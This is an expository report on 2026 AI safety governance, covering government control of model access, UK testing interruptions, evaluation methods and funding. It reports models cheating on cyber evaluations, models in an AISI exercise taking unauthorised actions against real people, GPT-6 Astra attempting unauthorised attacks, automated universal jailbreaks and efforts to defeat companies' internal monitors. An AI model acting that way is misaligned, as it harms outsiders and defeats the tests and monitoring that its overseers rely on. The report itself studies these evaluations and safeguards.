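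In July the government's control extended to individual customers. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a programme that gave selected organisations access to powerful cyber models, and had chosen the members themselves until then. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cited a CNBC report that both lists now needed government approval. The White House still described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

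The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that officials told companies they planned to review only closed models. Early testing is most useful for open models, because nobody can recall them after release, so it is hard to see a safety reason for leaving them out.

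In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, listed what outsiders still could not find out about the AI testing framework: which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

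By contrast, the pact that Trump announced on 29 September was public but unenforceable. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that the companies promised to maintain robust internal controls and bring in outside auditors, who would check, among other things, that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it mentions no penalties, and the companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. American developers also work under an unpublished framework that can delay a release.

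Meanwhile the White House was taking more control of CAISI. In about April 2026, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, to help manage the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to both men. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a desire to have the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

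That aim is reasonable, because a test result is of little use to a decision-maker who gets it after the launch. But Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and Cairncross had helped stop CAISSI's reports. When the same few people oversee the tests, influence the release and control what the public reads, an outsider can't tell whether they held a model back because of a bad result or because they disliked the company. Transformer raised this doubt about the action of 12 June, given the administration's poor relationship with Anthropic.

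### Britain's 17 days without access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says it was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not been able to test before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's announcement, which said that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model and that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic and others. AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model at about the same time, so the problem seemed to be limited to Anthropic.

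Four weeks before the launch, AISI had published its first report on the July accident, in which Mythos 5 was the model most at fault. The timing made it easy to suspect a grudge. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) paired the two events in its headline, but noted that Anthropic had given no reason for withholding the model and had not linked them.

On 24 September Politico reported a different explanation, that the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, sets out what each side said. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received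 the models, "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

The claim about a standing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with it. The security argument is better, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software threatens every system that has not been repaired, and each additional group of testers is another place from which it could leak or escape. The official could have cited AISI's accident in July as a good example, but the quoted reasons concerned nationality and who should test first.

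Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI clearly missed. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to three other models that the companies had launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The link is plausible, but neither company confirmed it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again. Reports in September had named only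 Anthropic and OpenAI, so the request may have covered more companies than was reported at the time.

Narayan confirmed the news in London the next day. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

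Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The companies had launched all four models by the time it ended. AISI could still examine them if it got access, but its findings could no longer change the terms on which they were first released.

### Would a legal right to test work better?

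Voluntary access is quick to set up. AISI was testing frontier models soon after its creation in 2023, whereas the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and the AI Office could not use its power to evaluate models until August 2026. The James Madison Institute makes the same point about the United States, where early sharing needed no new law. But voluntary access can be lost even faster than it is set up. In September, a single request from a White House office was enough to end it, and Britain had no legal means of objecting.

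Supporters of voluntary access also expect more candour from a company that cooperates willingly. On paper the EU does better, since the Commission can demand the same access that a company's employees have. But a law can't make an engineer mention a problem that the inspectors didn't know to ask about. The aftermath of the July accident is decent evidence for voluntary access on this point, because Anthropic examined its own model's conduct and published the unflattering result alongside AISI's, though no British law required it to.

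The argument from shared expertise is weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government for less than private companies would pay them. The chance to work on unreleased models presumably helps attract them, but an institute with a legal right to those models could offer the same work. Such an institute might lose some informal help from developers' staff if those staff came to see its testers as inspectors.

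A legal right of access to models would help most by protecting institutes' independence. An institute that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism. AISI doesn't seem to have done so over Mythos 5, since it published a second critical report in October, less than two weeks after regaining access. But that is only one case, and outsiders can't see the reports an institute decides not to write. For more than three weeks in September, outsiders couldn't be sure whether Anthropic was withholding the model to obey the White House or to punish AISI. If the law had required Anthropic to provide the model, the company would have had to give its reasons for refusing.

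A British right to test would probably not have secured access to every model. It would most naturally apply to models on sale in Britain, as the EU's rules apply to models on the EU market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the right probably wouldn't have covered it. The right would have covered the three models of 22 September if the companies sold them in Britain, and the companies could then have told the White House that British law required the tests.

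A legal right to access models might not have prevented the interruption, but it would have made it harder for Washington to impose and more visible. The White House could still have responded with export controls, as it did in June, and a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably have obeyed the one that controls its headquarters and most of its servers. But Washington would then have had to take formal legal action against an ally. In September it only had to make a request, which the public learned about from a newspaper.

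American opponents of a statute fear that a government would abuse it. The James Madison Institute warned in May that a regulatory "choke point" would inevitably become a tool of political power, however good the intentions behind it. The administration gained control over releases that summer without a statute, which supports the opponents' fear but not their remedy of rejecting a statute. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the result in June as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

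Three days after the June order was signed, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) drew the opposite lesson from it in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*: the order had built much of what a workable system needs, including a benchmark to show when a model becomes dangerous, but had made none of it mandatory. A statute could also have set a deadline for the government's answer and given the company a right of appeal, neither of which Anthropic had on 12 June. Opponents of a statute are right that a badly drafted law could legalise the same discretion, and a Congress in a hurry might well pass one.

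Much of this dispute confuses the power to examine a model before release with the power to delay its release, but a legislature can grant one without the other. The officials who in May wanted a first look without a veto recognized the difference. A legal right to examine models, with no power over their release, would give politicians much less to abuse and would keep testers from losing access whenever they annoyed someone. It would leave open who should act on a bad result, as the tests of Kimi K3 did. The case for it is still strong, because a regulator can't act on a danger if nobody was allowed to test for it.

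## How safety institutes choose and run their tests

Once an institute has a model, it usually has a few weeks to decide what to test for and how thoroughly. AISI has publicly described its methods, and it used most of them in a July 2026 test. It wanted to know how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. One of the models it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June.

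### Choosing the models and the dangers

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, said the institute concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best ones available. AISI can estimate which models those are from the amount of computing used to train them, a measure the EU and California also use, but it conceded that this method could miss dangerous systems. It chose GLM-5.2 for a narrower reason, which was that it might be the open model best at hacking. Because the model was open, AISI needed nobody's permission to test it.

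In 2024, AISI listed four areas of risk: misuse for chemical, biological or cyber attacks; effects on people and society, such as manipulation; systems that act on their own in ways that limit human oversight; and weak safeguards. It said it prioritised the dangers that could do the most harm, those where government has special expertise, and work that others were not already doing.

The preference for government expertise steers testing towards national security risks. An intelligence agency may know which step in making a weapon stops most terrorists, while a university team probably doesn't. AISI uses such knowledge to work out the steps by which a model's ability could lead to real harm, and then designs tests for those steps. For the imagined model and its pathogen claim, testers would concentrate on the laboratory steps where amateurs usually fail.

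The institute's mandate has also narrowed. In 2023 the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* put both safety and security in scope. AISI now describes its evaluations as covering risks to "national security and public safety", and it has said since February 2025 that it will not focus on bias. The American framework of August 2026 is narrower still. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its purpose as testing advanced models' hacking abilities.

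AISI's publications focus heavily on cyber risk. Between January and late October 2026, it put out about ten blog posts on cyber attack or defence and two on biology, both on 26 October. These counts probably exaggerate the difference in effort, because findings about pathogens are more dangerous to publish. Cyber tests are also easier to run, since a computer can check whether a model has broken into another computer, but no responsible tester would check whether a model can help someone make a real pathogen. AISI's mandate now leaves problems such as biased hiring models to others, though it still published work in 2026 on chatbots that flatter their users and on whether AI systems admit to being AI.

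### Building and running a test

AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a software framework it released free to the public in April 2024. An Inspect test consists mainly of a set of problems, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer. In a cyber test, the procedure might give the model a command line and let it work alone through many steps. AISI often hides a "flag", such as a string of characters, in a target computer. The scorer automatically records a success if the model returns the right string, so a small team can run many attempts.

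Open-ended questions about biology are harder to score. Specialists write a list of what a good answer must contain, and a second AI model grades the answers against it. AISI then compares the grader's marks with those of human experts and adjusts the grader.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes, including the American one, also use Inspect. In June 2026 AISI released more of its testing software, with a guide for organisations that want to build their own testing platform.

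Because time was short, AISI was piloting three tiers of testing in 2024. Automated tests came first and took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they found something surprising or worrying, specialists spent another week or two devising new attacks and studying individual successes and failures. Several weeks of intensive work, which could include an uplift study, followed only if that stage showed a large jump in ability or a worrying result. The whole sequence could easily take longer than the 30 days that the American order allows before a release.

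The first tier is a weak point because, if the automated questions miss an ability, nobody orders the slower tests that might have found it. AISI called it an open question how far quick tests can replace slow ones.

### Getting a model to do its best

A casual test may greatly understate what a determined attacker could get a model to do, so testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. AISI rewrites its prompts, adjusts the model's settings, trains it further on similar tasks, gets round its safeguards and gives it extra tools. It does this tuning on separate tasks from the ones it scores. In 2024 AISI said it was still far from being able to claim that its results came close to a model's full ability.

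Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. A model works through a problem by producing tokens, which are short pieces of text, and testers cap the number to control costs. In 2026 AISI reported that raising these caps changed how capable the models appeared and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. A model that fails a task under an institute's cap might succeed for a well-funded criminal group that allows it more tokens.

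Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the flag by a shortcut the designers overlooked gets the same score as one that carries out the attack, so someone has to read the record of what the model did. These records can be very long, and AISI has built software to help people follow them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

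AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the full results for GLM-5.2 and for V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, while eight called for ten or more years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

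AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier. AISI based its range of four to seven months on these two tests.

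That range describes the best open model better than open models in general. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and already behind the frontier, so its lag there was longer than seven months. The earlier lag of six to ten months comes from internal tests, so it is hard for outsiders to check that the lag has narrowed. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

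The American institute, then called CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 separately in July. It judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December (CAISI, 2026). This implies a lag of about six months. CAISI also measured software, science and general knowledge, so its result only loosely supports AISI's figure.

The difference in price may matter as much to defenders as the difference in time. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one run with either of the closed Opus models. V4-Pro's safeguards would hardly slow an attacker down, since it refused tasks only occasionally and AISI's testers got round the refusals by asking again.

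The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run company. AISI later built a more realistic network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 2 December that two OpenAI models had already broken into it without human help, and *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) identified them as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review their risk assessments. AISI now needs a harder test if it wants to measure how much better the next models are.

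### How well safeguards hold

For closed models, the danger also depends on how easily someone can get round the safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI's specialists timed how long they took to find a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. But the specialists found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

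A jailbreak that takes an expert several hours to find would deter a casual attacker, but would barely delay a group that spends months planning an attack. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak become a poor measure of how safe a model is.

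### What the institutes publish, and whether their results agree

AISI used to say very little about its methods. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the institute would not disclose detailed results or methods because people might use them to manipulate the tests. The concern is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them without making it safer.

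AISI's account of GLM-5.2 is much more open. It gives the number and difficulty of the tasks, the limits on each attempt, the costs and the weaknesses of the method. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for a similar policy. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to explain the purpose and method of a test, but to withhold sensitive biological and cyber questions and the details of jailbreaks. Under that policy, the public can judge whether a test was well designed but has to rely on other institutes to repeat it.

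The international network of institutes has been working on how to make such checks meaningful. In a joint exercise in July 2025, Singapore's institute led tests of whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and AISI led tests of cyber risk. Singapore's tests covered two models in nine languages and also examined how well AI models could judge the behaviour of other AI systems. The organisers were more interested in problems of method than in the scores. Two institutes that set different token limits, or instruct their graders differently, can reach different conclusions about the same model.

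In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice. It covers how to choose a test, how to draw out a model's ability and which records to keep. To make results comparable, it recommends paying attention to the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. This should help, though the guide is only advisory.

AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. A joint test gives both governments the same result, but it is a weaker check than two separate tests because a mistake in the shared design would mislead both.

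### When a test harmed its testers' case

AISI's accident in July, when models under test took unauthorised actions against real people, happened during an exercise to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in early August, gives several causes. Testers had left the internet open so that the models could download tools. In some runs, faulty instructions led a model to believe that it could not solve the problem by permitted means. The faulty instructions don't explain everything, since models also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

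The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff did not notice them until 28 July. They were relying on general monitoring of the institute's systems, and nobody was watching the test as it ran. Once alerted, they stopped the test within an hour. Until then, the main protection had been the caution of the people the models approached, one of whom recognised the malicious code and refused it. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

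AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing after making three changes. Testers now have to justify giving a model internet access, and they limit what it can reach. New monitoring tracks each test live and can block a model that goes out of bounds. AISI also redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and added checks that the task can be solved as intended.

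The pause covered all four September launches, so AISI could not have run its highest-risk cyber tests on those models before release even if it had received them in good time. The dispute over access tended to obscure this.

The accident is a strong argument for checking the testers as well as the models, because people outside the institute bear part of the risk. AISI handled the aftermath well. It told the affected parties, published an embarrassing account and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. But a review after the event could only help with later tests, whereas an outsider who had read the plan beforehand might have asked why the models needed unrestricted internet access or who would be watching them. Governments have begun to treat the security of testing as a separate subject, and Australia's now offers a publication called *Securing AI testing environments*.

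AISI also based a test on the accident. In simulations it reported on 28 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than the company's earlier models did.

### Risks that arise before release

The models in the July accident did the damage while people were still studying them, not while acting for a customer. A developer that tests its own models or uses them in its research runs the same kind of risk, and a check shortly before launch comes too late to prevent such an accident.

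In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI said that progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers were now emerging during development itself. It set out the controls it considered most urgent and offered to work on them with developers and bodies such as CAISSI. The resulting practices could later feed into formal technical standards. AISI said it was not trying to impose requirements.

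This widens AISI's attention from the finished model to how a company works. AISI had already begun this work by July 2026, when it described its efforts to defeat frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which are meant to catch models misbehaving inside the company.

The concern became more prominent in late November, when AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In the passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, AISI said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though how far it would go was "highly uncertain" (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AISI also sees "significant limitations" in today's safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work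 on more powerful systems.

If AISI is right about the danger, voluntary good practice seems a mild response. The companies most likely to adopt it already take the risk seriously, and AISI has even less leverage over a model that a company never plans to sell. But a legislature would have trouble saying today what a developer must do, because the practices are still being worked out. Once agreed, they could eventually give regulators something to enforce. The EU already requires developers to test with state-of-the-art methods, so a respected technical body's account of good practice would help the AI Office argue that a company had fallen short.

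### Staff and money

AISI's technical team has grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 people. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. The British government gave AISI's predecessor, a 2023 taskforce, an initial £100 million. Other governments started with less. The US Congress allowed its institute up to $10 million for 2024, and Canada launched its own that year with C$50 million over five years. These opening budgets are a poor guide to what the institutes spend now.

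Even a hundred specialists are few for the work of testing each new frontier model in several areas of risk, replacing tests that have become too easy, monitoring their own experiments and now helping to write good practice for developers. France's institute has published advice for evaluators in this position, recommending that they first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, and that they begin with light tests to show whether a longer study is worthwhile.

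Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. They suggest that running fewer pre-release tests would free some staff for other work, such as helping British assurance firms and studying how to verify what AI agents do. However, outside firms can take over these tests only if developers give them the same access as AISI, and few of these firms have security staff who could catch a model attacking strangers on the internet.

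## How philanthropic funders decide what to pay for

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, takes no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. A few foundations and advisers to wealthy donors largely decide whether organisations like METR can exist and what they can afford to study.

### Who gives, and how much

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the fullest public list of these donors. Manifund runs an online grants platform and is one of the smaller funders on the list. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026.

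| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Coefficient's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit that also covers other causes |
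| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | The main 2026 round, without three smaller ones |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | A forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Totals so far and estimates |
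| All listed funders | 566 | 1,852 | Sum of the rows, with some money counted twice |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It accounts for 72% of the listed giving in 2025 and 54% of the forecast for 2026.

Among the other large funders, Longview mostly advises donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. SFF distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, mainly supports academics. It also contributes to the Alignment Project, AISI's fund for research on making AI follow human intent.

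Both percentages are rough. Manifund calculated Coefficient's 2025 figure by adding up two of its public funds. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, which would lower its share to 69%. The 2026 forecasts are less certain. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not listed them publicly. If the foundation gave only $130 million, Coefficient's share would rise to 58%.

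Some money also appears in the table twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, which itself makes grants. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding those two sums to Coefficient's total would raise Coefficient's share of the 2026 forecast to about 56%. On any of these calculations, more than half of the listed money passes through Coefficient or comes from its main donors.

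These totals cover AI safety in general, including policy work, training courses and research on how to build safer models. Only part of the money pays for assurance, and Manifund doesn't separate that part out.

### Three ways to get a grant

Suppose a university team wants to run the uplift study on pathogens that no company would commission. It could answer an open call, in which a funder lists the subjects it cares about and invites applications. Coefficient Giving published a detailed call for technical safety research in early 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped raise Coefficient's giving in that field from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The money went to more than 200 projects and organisations.

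Applying for philanthropic funding can be quick. In its 2026 call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on countries other than the United States and China. It thought these countries could serve as independent evaluators, among other roles. The foundation estimated that a first application would take less than an hour and promised a final decision within eight weeks.

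In an open call, the funder chooses the subject and applicants propose projects. Some funds let applicants choose the subject too. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that taking applications from anyone at any time finds "projects nobody thought to ask for". That is a good reason to keep such a fund going, but this one expects to give only about $4 million in 2026.

If the university team did well, it could ask for a renewal. The funder has already seen its work, so the decision takes less investigation, and the sums can grow fast. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, won a $68 million renewal from Coefficient in 2026, more than twice what it had received over the previous four years. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient in October, which Epoch can largely spend as it chooses, and smaller sums for specific purposes,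 such as $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centres. An unrestricted renewal lets the grantee set its own priorities, but it goes to people already in the field.

In the third case, the funder acts before anyone applies. For example, it might decide that someone should run uplift studies on every new model, find a biologist willing to leave a job, and pay for a new organisation. In a letter, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that this takes far more work per dollar at first than other grants, but can produce better results later. He wrote that for some of its best grants, Coefficient had to recruit the founder before there was anything to fund.

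In September 2026 Coefficient Giving turned this method into a public campaign. Its *Project Tailwind* asks for founders to take on "critical, basic problems that no one owns", and offers a bounty to people who refer successful ones. It cites aviation's certification authorities and finance's independent auditors as examples of what AI lacks. Funding ranges from $200,000 for an idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand.

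Funders can approve large grants quickly. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

### How new organisations change what gets tested

A funder that looks for founders has to decide which problem matters before it has any applicants, so this method gives it more influence over the direction of AI assurance than the other two do. But it can be hard to tell from public records whether the funder or the founder had the idea. The best-known nonprofits in AI assurance appear to have had founders with plans of their own, though funders still decided which plans went ahead by choosing which nonprofits got a first large grant.

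In an early example, Open Philanthropy in effect added deception to the list of things people test AI models for by funding Apollo Research. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a start-up grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023 for a new organisation that would study, among other things, how to detect whether a model is deceiving people. At the time, no law required developers to run such a test, and Britain's taskforce did not become a safety institute until five months later. Open Philanthropy later gave Apollo $2,178,700 for general support, by then describing it as an organisation that develops evaluations.

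METR grew in a similar way, with different donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says that the Audacious Project, a funding collaboration, raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million the same year, although METR's money probably had to last longer.

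The newest of the three is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. It was set up to develop standards for audits of frontier developers and persuade people to require those audits, and it doesn't test models itself. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years' work. Coefficient is one of its funders. AVERI may influence priorities more than a testing team with the same budget, because auditors who adopt its standards will look for what those standards mention.

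Donors who start organisations also decide what those organisations leave out. Coefficient automatically filters out Project Tailwind proposals that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI, which would include a plan to test hiring software for ethnic bias. AISI doesn't focus on bias either. Coefficient is entitled to concentrate on the dangers it considers worst, and few others were paying for work on them when it began. But when the largest donor and the leading public institute focus on much the same dangers, the donor does less to fill the institute's gaps.

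In his letter, Berger warns against becoming a "strategic funder" that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A funder that backs any good proposal, whatever its strategy, is more likely to learn from people who know the subject better. Coefficient wants to do some of both, and Berger doesn't claim to have found the right balance.

### Too little money or too few grantmakers?

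Coefficient says its main shortage is staff. In May 2026 it told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when a post went unfilled, that money usually stayed unspent for another year. In September it again called staff time the main limit on its work.

Some people in the field found this hard to believe. They could name organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million. Critics also asked why Coefficient couldn't work like SFF, whose part-time recommenders look into applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to them.

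Coefficient replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants to depend less on Coefficient, or because its use for the money is worthwhile but not as good as Coefficient's other options. It may also have grown since its last grant, or be waiting its turn for a renewal review. Coefficient also said it would spend most of its new staff time finding gaps and recruiting founders, which takes much longer than answering applications.

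The first two reasons are fair, although an outsider can't easily check the second. The last two mostly support the critics' point. If known organisations are waiting only because nobody has had time to read their renewals, a quick, modest top-up seems better than leaving the money unspent.

By September Coefficient had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. In August alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in the whole of 2025. It can't have tripled its experienced staff in that time, so part of the shortage must have come from its own procedures. In mid-October its careers page listed no open roles, though this may only have been a gap between hiring rounds.

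A shortage of grantmakers also affects who gets money. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams, so each has about $23 million to give away in 2026. Giving one known laboratory $70 million takes much less work than giving 70 university teams $1 million each. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. The university team with the uplift study may not get a grant even if Coefficient has plenty of money and likes the idea.

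### An older model from engineering

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering safety charity, funded assurance research before most AI safety funders took an interest in it. In 2016 it reviewed the prospects for robots and other autonomous systems. According to the University of York, the review found that one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from these systems was the difficulty of assuring and regulating them, especially their safety. The foundation and the university then put £12 million into the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which ran at York from 2018 to 2023.

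The programme worked on real machines with the people who wanted to use them. It paid for 26 "demonstrator" projects, in which partners tried to show that a particular system was safe. The projects covered fields including shipping, space and healthcare, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. York's staff turned what they learned into free guidance for businesses. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* also reports 169 peer-reviewed papers, more than 1,000 people trained, and contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications.

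Those are respectable results for about £2 million a year, but they are counts of activity reported by the organisation that carried it out. York says the projects influenced regulation and policy, which is plausible, since British government publications cite some of them as case studies. Nobody has shown how many accidents the guidance prevented, and doing so would be very hard.

The foundation and the university then set up a permanent successor, the £10 million Centre for Assuring Autonomy, in April 2024. According to the University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024), one of the centre's three research priorities is assuring systems after they go into use. Irwin and Joan Jacobs gave £2 million for scholarships. An associated doctoral programme planned to admit 12 students that September.

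York's programme trained people whom regulators and companies could later hire, and it gave researchers years to study each type of machine. It was also slow, starting two years after the review, and frontier models change completely in less time than that. Coefficient's 12-day approval is better suited to a danger that might arrive soon. York's approach suits longer-term uses, such as a hospital that will run the same kind of system for a decade. Both approaches need funding, and York's entire six-year budget was far smaller than Epoch's latest renewal.

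### How independent is the money?

The best argument for philanthropic funding is that someone other than the developer pays for scrutiny of the developer. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this was a natural role for philanthropy because governments move more slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He also said government institutes had struggled to keep staff, but that problem can't be as general as he suggests, because AISI's technical team has more than tripled since 2024.

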